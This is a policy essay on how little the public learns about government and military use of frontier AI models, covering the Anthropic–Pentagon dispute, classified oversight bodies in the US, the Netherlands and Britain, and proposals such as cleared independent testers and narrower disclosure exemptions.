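Exempt use can also be public. The Pentagon does not have to list GenAI.mil, but it advertises the platform, names the models and publicizes the number of users. The public knows more about who uses frontier models there than at many civilian departments, which can simply certify that staff use commercial AI for drafting. But the public does not get the details an inventory entry would add, such as whether a tool is high-impact and whether anyone tested it before deployment.

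Outsiders know least about use on classified networks. The only useful starting point is Maven's 100,000 users, not all of whom necessarily use its language models. If a quarter do, and nobody else on a classified network uses one, the total is 25,000. My guess at a plausible maximum is half a million, the number of people who use GenAI.mil almost daily, though nothing in the public record rules out a higher figure. On these assumptions, somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent of federal users work with frontier models in classified settings. Intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon would add to the total, but they do not appear to publish any user numbers.

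### How much testing is missing

The public sees very little of the government's testing. By May 2026 CAISI had published at most one in eight of its evaluations, and about one in twenty if only American models count. Since then the NSA has taken over much of the work without publishing a total, so the public can no longer calculate what share is published.

Developers test their models far more often than governments do and publish many of the results, so most of what a reader would want to know about a commercial model's abilities is still available. Much less is public about the versions the military uses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, describes the ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil as special versions. The Pentagon announced that these had been approved for sensitive data, but that approval concerns the security of the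 computers that store and process the information. An approved model could still give wrong answers about, for example, ammunition stocks.

Warren asked how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. Neither question has a public answer. The department may well run such tests, which its own policies encourage, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

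The Pentagon's inspector general has examined some military AI in use, but classified its findings. It issued its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* in February 2026 and says "no redacted version is available". A public index of federal audits shows that the report made one recommendation, which remains open, but the index gives only "Report is Classified." in place of the recommendation's text.

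In June the Pentagon's inspector general began checking whether the department had acted on the inspector general's earlier recommendations. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists five earlier reports, three about AI and two about quantum technology. The AI report on the AI office's overdue policies is public. The other two, which cover Maven and software for processing human language, are classified. Intelligence agencies use both tools. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that the public can more easily find out whether the Pentagon has completed its AI policies than how well its AI tools work.

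### Eight facts about a model

Totals of users or tests don't show what kind of information is missing, so the table lists eight facts that someone might want to know about a frontier model and gives the usual status of each in late 2026. It describes what becomes public in practice, which is sometimes more than the disclosure laws require and sometimes less.

| Fact | Commercial model | Government variant | Model built only for a state |
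| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Public | Public if the developer or customer announces it | Public if the state announces it |
| Ability scores | Public | None published so far | Usually secret |
| Safeguards | Mostly public | General description, without figures | Usually secret |
| Incidents | Some, mainly through the press | Mainly through leaks | Mainly through leaks |
| Customers | Some, by choice | Often the department, seldom the unit | The state itself |
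| Uses | Intended uses and some real ones | Broad categories | Broad categories at most |
| Government test results | Seldom, for American models | Secret | Secret |
| Altered versions | Public if on general sale | Usually secret | Usually secret |

The largest losses come between the first two columns, because the commercial model's test report may not apply to the variant. Readers can still reasonably guess the variant's general abilities, since a company would have little reason to make its product worse at mathematics or programming, but guesses about its safeguards are much less reliable.

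The table lists incidents involving commercial models as partly public because some of the millions of customers tell journalists or post examples online when something goes wrong. The official reports are confidential in California and New York. By contrast, nearly everyone who could notice a failure in a classified variant has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The last column is mostly a prediction, since no Western government is known to have trained a frontier model for its own exclusive use. Smaller examples suggest that the public would often learn that such a model existed. The Air Force built its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, before GenAI.mil existed, and GAO has described its purpose and the unusual agreement the service used to support it. A frontier model would also need a very large data centre, which is difficult to hide from neighbours, electricity companies and satellites, although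 the government could still conceal what it was for.

If an army uses an unmodified open-weight model, anyone can test the same model, even if the army's use of it is secret. But if the army retrains the model on classified data, outsiders can test only the original.

### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

Most of what the public knows about frontier models on American classified networks comes from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the software for "all lawful purposes". After negotiations failed in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

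Before the split, Claude had been the military's main frontier model for classified work, but few outsiders knew how it was used. In a public statement during the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed some of its uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The list supported the company's case that it was a willing military supplier with only two objections. It gave no information about how often the military used Claude for these tasks or how well the model did them.

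The Wall Street Journal, drawing on a leak, reported in February that the military had used Claude, through software from the contractor Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude did. It might have summarised documents weeks before the raid or helped to process intelligence during it, and the two uses would raise very different questions about oversight.

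In court papers filed in March, Anthropic said it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the government's classified systems. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both could be partly right, because a developer with no access to a running model still decides how to train the next version. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the risk was without knowing how the Pentagon installs and updates its models.

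The courts did not settle the matter for the public either. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. The Pentagon had also designated the company a supply chain risk under a second law, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the government's argument about the company's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

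Pentagon officials have also disclosed details of classified use when it helped them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other companies' models. He added that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", that Maven, a classified targeting system, had switched months earlier, and that its users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Michael thus confirmed which models Maven used, which no inventory would have required the department to publish.

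These remarks are useful evidence but hard to check. Michael did not explain whether the 90 per cent referred to systems, users or computing time. He had an obvious interest in showing that the military could manage without Anthropic, and he gave no test results for the comparison between models. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was also using Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, well after the order to remove the company's products. That use may have been part of the remaining 10 per cent, or the department may have left it out of the calculation.

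Other officials, speaking anonymously, were less positive about military AI. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official was mainly complaining that GenAI.mil lacks features such as access to an email inbox. This does not contradict Michael, who was comparing models in Maven, but readers who saw only one of the two remarks would judge the Pentagon's progress very differently depending on which one they saw.

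The evidence is also selective because much more of it concerns Anthropic than the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google's models were the first on GenAI.mil, and the company has an agreement for classified networks, but far less has emerged about what the military does with Gemini there. If Anthropic had accepted the same terms, there would have been no lawsuit, and Amodei and Michael would have had much less reason to discuss Claude's classified work in public.

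Even this dispute has not led anyone involved to publish an error rate for Claude in military use, the number of people who relied on it, or an example of a decision it got wrong. Anthropic had little reason to publicize its model's mistakes while it was defending its reputation. Reports of serious failures would also have embarrassed the Pentagon, which had relied on the model for its most sensitive work.

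## Whether closed oversight can replace publication

Defenders of broad national-security exemptions can accept that the public sees little of military and intelligence AI. They can still argue that agencies have to answer for these uses, because people with clearance check them on the public's behalf. Governments and their supporters usually make the points separately, but together they form an argument with four premises:

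1. Some facts about security uses of AI must stay secret.
2. The exemptions withhold little beyond those facts.
3. Cleared overseers see what the public cannot.
4. Those overseers have the access, skill and independence to act on what they see.

If all four hold, accountability survives without publication.

### What has to stay secret

Almost nobody disputes that some facts must stay secret, such as the flaws that Mythos found in classified networks and the questions in the NSA's cyber benchmark. But the need for secrecy can end. In December 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, finished a classified report on XKEYSCORE, a tool that the NSA uses to analyse intelligence. The board later got approval to release an unclassified version, according to its *Events and Press* page, so some of the report had either never needed secrecy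 or no longer did.

Exemptions withhold little additional information about the most sensitive work, such as the NSA's hacking tools, which would stay classified without them. Officials also argue that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination. A foreign intelligence service that knew which office used which model, on which network and since when, would have a better idea of where to attack.

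That argument supports hiding details, but it is a poor reason to exempt whole institutions. The Pentagon does not have to list even its routine office tools, yet it advertises GenAI.mil, so it evidently sees little danger in disclosing basic facts about such tools. The intelligence agencies disclose less. In a 2024 public comment, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that, to its author's knowledge, no specifics about how these agencies use AI against terrorism had become public. Some specifics would be harmless to disclose, such as whether analysts use AI to translate documents.

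### What American overseers may inspect

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) shows how much closed oversight can achieve. Its members can read classified records, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits the board with a major role in exposing violations under Section 702, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant.

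The board has also examined AI. Its staff studied the face-recognition system at airport checkpoints and recommended improvements, according to PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* page. In November 2025 the board reported that AI tools such as Clearview, which matches faces against a huge collection of photographs, had become key to the FBI's work. According to Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, the report also disclosed for the first time that the FBI uses commercially available data. The public would probably not have learned this from an inventory.

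However, PCLOB's legal remit is limited to counterterrorism. If the NSA used a frontier model to break into Chinese military networks, the board would have no clear right to review that use. The other American overseers have gaps too.

| Overseer | What it may inspect | Where its access ends | AI it has examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Classified programmes and budgets | The President can limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders | The NSA director's account of the Mythos test, given to Senator Warner |
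| GAO | Most federal agencies' records | It cannot sue for certain intelligence records | The Pentagon's classified list of AI activities |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | The defence secretary can stop some audits but must explain why to Congress | Maven and language-processing software, in classified reports |
| PCLOB | Classified records on counterterrorism | Other intelligence and military work | Airport face recognition and FBI tools |
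| Courts | Documents at issue in a case | They can act only when someone sues | Legal disputes about AI, but apparently no test results for a classified model |

Courts are the only bodies in the table that can order an agency to release a record. In a freedom-of-information case, a judge may read a classified document in private to decide whether the agency can withhold it, but judges often rely on an official's sworn statement instead. They decide only whether the secrecy is lawful, so in the suit over the White House's testing framework, a judge could read all seven pages and uphold their classification without considering whether the tests are any good.

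Challenging a secret programme itself is even harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. Someone who suspects that an AI model put them on a watchlist would face a similar problem.

### Dutch and British overseers

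The Netherlands gives its overseers unusually good access. The CTIVD, a committee that supervises the two Dutch intelligence services, can look directly into their computer systems. The services' staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can hire outside experts. *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD's annual report, sets out these powers. A second body, the TIB, reviews ministers' permissions for intrusive methods such as hacking, and its decisions are binding.

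In late September 2025 the CTIVD announced an inquiry into how the services use AI and automated data analysis. It wanted a general picture of these uses and an estimate of the risks to citizens' rights before deciding whether to investigate if the uses were legal. The annual report gives no findings, but the inquiry is one of the few known cases of an outside overseer examining AI across a whole intelligence service. Even with direct access to the services' computers, the CTIVD had to begin by finding out what AI the services used, which suggests why inventories matter.

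In Britain, judges who work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner authorise and inspect the use of surveillance powers by more than 600 public authorities, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Surveillance law defines their work, so they would see an AI tool that searches intercepted messages but might have no reason to look at one that writes software for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

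Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a wider remit, which covers the agencies' policies, spending, administration and operations. Its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) lists an inquiry on cloud technology for that period but none specifically on AI. The committee complains of a "significant - and widening - gap" in oversight. The government has given intelligence work to new teams in other departments without adding those teams to the agreement that defines the committee's remit. The ordinary parliamentary committees for those departments are not equipped to examine secret work.

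Overseers also depend on agencies to tell them the truth. In July 2025 the High Court in London found that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had given false evidence about what it had told a BBC journalist about an informant known as Agent X. The journalist's records exposed the falsehood. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that the commissioner's office carried out no inspections on the matter in 2024, while the litigation continued. AI logs could make some false statements easier to detect, but only if the agency keeps the logs and an inspector knows to ask for them.

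### The skill to judge a frontier model

An overseer with full access still has to understand what it finds, and few overseers have much technical staff. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes the panel that advises the British commissioner on technology as a group of six, led by Muffy Calder, a computer scientist whose research includes AI. Six good advisers can ask the right questions about a search tool, but they could not rerun a developer's full set of safety tests on every new model.

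Overseers who lack technical expertise can borrow it, as the CTIVD may do, or require the agency to run tests and explain the results. An inspector does not need to know how to train models to notice that an agency never measured its error rate. These methods work for routine checks, but they work less well when the agency's own testers have made a technical mistake.

If VandeHei is right that only the NSA has the skills to test the top models, no other federal agency can tell whether the NSA tested them well. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also finds that no existing federal body combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department's AI work requires.

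The agencies that share the testing work have lost people as well. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, reports that the civilian cybersecurity agency lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, while the NSA mostly escaped cuts but went through a political purge of its leadership. The article describes Congress as "missing in action". Congress could hold hearings, set binding standards or fund an independent testing authority, but it had done none of these when the article appeared in June, though the testing order was then only two weeks old.

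### Independence in practice

PCLOB normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. Early in 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was unlawful. He wrote that unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

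The government appealed, and on 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's decision (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The judges then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered the President's power to remove a member of another agency (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026), urged the court to side with the fired members.

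The board has issued staff reports under rules that its full membership adopted in October 2024. One, in April 2026, largely praised Section 702 shortly before Congress had to renew it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report". The staff may have reached the right conclusions, and the board's earlier report on the FBI's AI tools, issued under the same rules, was useful. But the public cannot read the classified evidence, so it has to trust the people who did, and a report by one member carries less weight than agreement between members of both parties. The board's independence also matters abroad, because the European Union relied substantially on its independent reports when accepting American safeguards for Europeans' personal data, according to an interview with LeBlanc in Just Security.

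By October 2025, the President had also fired the inspectors general of 16 agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominees for Watchdog Posts Assert Independence at Hearing* (2025). One was the Defense Department's inspector general, whose successors have kept examining AI, as the 2026 report on Maven shows, though they know that the President can remove them too.

GAO has better protection because it works for Congress. According to GAO, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people to head it, the President nominates one, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The head serves a single 15-year term, so has no need to please anyone to win another. An acting head took over in late December 2025 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, 2026). In November 2026 the Senate Committee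 on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took up Trump's nomination of Eric Ueland for the post (*Nominations*, 2026). The committee had considered him in 2025 for a senior job at OMB (*Nomination of Scott Kupor and Eric M. Ueland*). If the Senate confirms him, he will be responsible for audits of the AI inventory rules that OMB writes, and the long term would protect him from both Trump and later presidents.

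A government can weaken an overseer by cutting its resources, as Britain's did. The Cabinet Office, a central government department, controls the staff and budget of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees parts of that department. For 2024–25, the Cabinet Office cut the committee's staff from about 15 full-time posts to 9 and its budget to £1.425 million. By then, the agencies the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee said it had at times been unable to perform its legal duties. Relations improved in July 2025, when a Prime Minister met the committee for the first time in over ten years, and ministers have since approved more staff.

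Closed oversight often needs some publicity to work. The Dutch overseer, the CTIVD, chooses its own investigations, but ministers can reject most of its conclusions. In December 2023 it told the heads of the Dutch services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies were unlawful because they lacked a proper statutory basis. The ministers disagreed. In February 2025 the CTIVD took the matter to parliament, and the services have since promised written rules. If the CTIVD could only have reported in secret to the same ministers, it would have had few options left after they disagreed.

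### The Big Brother Watch judgment

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered what closed oversight must include. The case concerned British bulk interception, the collection of huge numbers of messages from communication lines. The judgment does not bind the United States or deal with AI models, but bulk interception and AI models present a similar problem. Agencies use both to process data about many people who will never know, so those people cannot easily complain.

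The Court held that bulk interception can be lawful. Milford (2021), writing for the barristers' chambers of the British government's counsel, explains that states have wide discretion in choosing what kind of interception system they need, but less over its safeguards. The Court listed eight matters it would examine, including the grounds for interception, the approval procedure, how long the agency keeps data and who supervises the agency.

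The official summary at the head of the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) judgment describes these as "end-to-end safeguards", because the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to searching and reading them. In practice, the Court required:

- a body independent of the government to approve the operation at the start
- supervision throughout, with detailed records at each stage
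- a later review by an independent body that can give binding decisions

Britain failed because ministers rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, the applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a named person without prior internal approval. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, adds that the system failed to protect journalists' sources. Britain had by then replaced those rules with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which introduced approval by judicial commissioners.

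Defenders of exemptions can cite the judgment, since the Court did not require Britain to publish its targets or search terms and accepted that an independent body can check secret work. But the case began only because of a leak. The American Society of International Law recounts that the complaints followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British surveillance. Britain already had overseers before the leak, but the complainants knew too little about the programmes to challenge them.

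If the same standard applied to AI, few governments would clearly meet it. Dutch and British overseers approve intrusive collection before it starts, but an agency usually needs no approval from them to run a new model on data it already holds. In the United States, a special court approves the yearly rules for Section 702, while the agencies decide which models to run on the collected data. Trump's 2026 memorandum requires testing but not independent approval or a record that an outside body can inspect.

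The judgment leaves it unclear how a court would treat AI analysis of stored data. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the Court for no longer treating access to stored data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. On that approach, a government could argue that running a language model over old intercepts needs no separate justification. The Court's view that intrusion grows at each stage supports the opposite answer, because a model can read millions of messages that no analyst would have opened.

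### Checks on legality and checks on science

Closed overseers are best at checking whether an agency followed the law. According to its annual report, the CTIVD supervises the legality of the services' work but leaves assessing its effectiveness to ministers, parliament and the national audit office. This distinction is less strict for AI because Dutch law requires the services to use trustworthy algorithms, so a very unreliable model could be unlawful.

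Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to summarise intercepted messages, and the model misses one threat in twenty when the speakers use slang. An inspector can check that the service had a warrant, deleted data on time and had an analyst read the summaries. But to find the fault, someone must build a test that includes slang. Outside scientists often find such problems because they try methods the original testers did not think of.

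Secret science can have some of the benefits of publication. The two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, review each other's classified work. Two cleared laboratories could test the same AI model separately and compare results, which would catch many mistakes. But they would have the same government customer and draw on a small group of people, and researchers elsewhere could not repeat the work or build on it.

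Overseers also cannot easily correct what the public believes. Senator Warner could not publish a classified test report to support his remark about Mythos, and the official who said Warner had misunderstood did not publish one either. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its software had two conflicting remarks to rely on. The same will happen whenever someone with a security clearance calls a model dangerous or safe and nobody can show the evidence.

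### Unclassified summaries and counts

Governments can publish part of the record and keep the rest secret. An unclassified summary is usually the most informative option. When the CTIVD investigated a suspected leak of state secrets, it published its report on the domestic intelligence service, the AIVD, and put the secret findings in an annex. Readers could learn that the CTIVD had found three unlawful acts, including the sharing of personal data that the service recorded only four years later. The CTIVD gave a different report from 2025 only to a parliamentary committee because it was too sensitive to publish at all.

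Public reports can also start a debate that secret ones cannot. In July 2026 Dutch ministers published their response to the CTIVD's report on large datasets, accepting most of the recommendations at least in part (Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026)). By August members of parliament were asking why the services had handled personal data carelessly, and the government had to answer in writing. A public summary of an AI test could give the model's version, its scores and the faults the testers found without revealing the test questions. The main risk is that the agency writes the summary and chooses what to leave out, so an overseer should check it against the full report.

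Publishing only counts takes less work than publishing fuller details, but it reveals less. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorisations to use surveillance powers in 2023 and says that judges refused few applications. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) found that the commissioner's annual reports "shed significant light" on how these powers work. But a low refusal rate could mean either that officials apply carefully or that judges approve too readily.

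American surveillance counts have the same weakness. Nextgov reports that the FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans' information more than 57,000 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025. PCLOB's staff thought the overall fall might mean agents were now too hesitant, while a privacy advocate could as easily see it as proof that many earlier searches had been unnecessary. The counts don't show which reading is right, but they make the debate possible. For military AI, useful counts would include high-impact systems, waivers of the testing rules and serious failures. An agency with only two such systems might have to report a range.

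### Delayed release

Many reasons for secrecy disappear over time. A software flaw is less dangerous after it is fixed, and a model's abilities are largely known once anyone can buy the model. Officials could therefore release records after a specific event, such as the sale of the model or the repair of the flaw, rather than after a fixed number of years. Under Executive Order 13526, records are usually declassified automatically 25 years after their creation, when a test of a 2026 model would be mainly of historical interest.

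Even a delay of two or three years would make the results almost useless to someone choosing a model, but the public could still judge whether officials had been right to restrict one. Officials who expect publication also have a reason to write down why they acted. However, staff would need time to review old records, and a reviewer could miss something sensitive. Tying publication to a fixed event also tempts an agency to argue that the event has not happened yet.

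### Cleared independent testers

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, has proposed adding outside assessors to the NSA's testing scheme. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the secret threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch its errors. The group wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, which contractors run for the government, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

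The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

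The time required could be the bigger drawback. If an outside assessment took ten days, the NSA would have only twenty of its thirty days left, unless it and the assessors worked at the same time. The assessors could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark whenever the NSA changes it and then examining only a sample of models.

The centres are also much more independent of developers than of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The NSA belongs to the department that would choose the assessors. It also sponsors one of the four candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking its own sponsor's work.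 The federation's separate plan for a National AI Laboratory would avoid that problem by putting a new centre under the Commerce Department, but the government would first have to fund and staff it. Under either plan, the public would not learn what the assessors concluded unless they could publish a short statement of whether they agreed with the NSA.

The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The criteria would describe what partners do without naming them. This would cost far less than outside testing. A power company that the government turned down could see whether it met the criteria, and a reporter could ask why a firm with no role in critical infrastructure had access. Officials would lose some freedom to make exceptions, though they could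 keep a provision for urgent cases.

### Exemptions limited to named duties

Legislators could also write narrower exemptions. Most current ones remove an agency or a system from a law altogether. A narrower one would lift only a specified duty, such as publishing an inventory entry. The agency would still have to test the system, keep a record of it and report serious failures to an inspector with security clearance. The EU's closed register for police systems already works in a similar way.

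One objection is that a central list of intelligence agencies' AI tools would be a valuable target for foreign spies. The risk is real, but the US government already accepts a similar one by requiring agencies to keep inventories of national security systems for the NSA's director. If each agency kept its own list, a single theft would do less damage. Another objection is that paperwork would slow the adoption of new models. Congress could limit the paperwork by requiring full records only for high-impact uses, and a line or two for low-impact ones such as drafting emails.

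Congress would also have to decide who reads the records. Under the 2024 framework, the inventory went to the national security adviser, who works for the same President as the agencies. Congress could use the yearly defence bill to require that the intelligence and armed services committees receive a copy, and to provide money for staff who understand AI.
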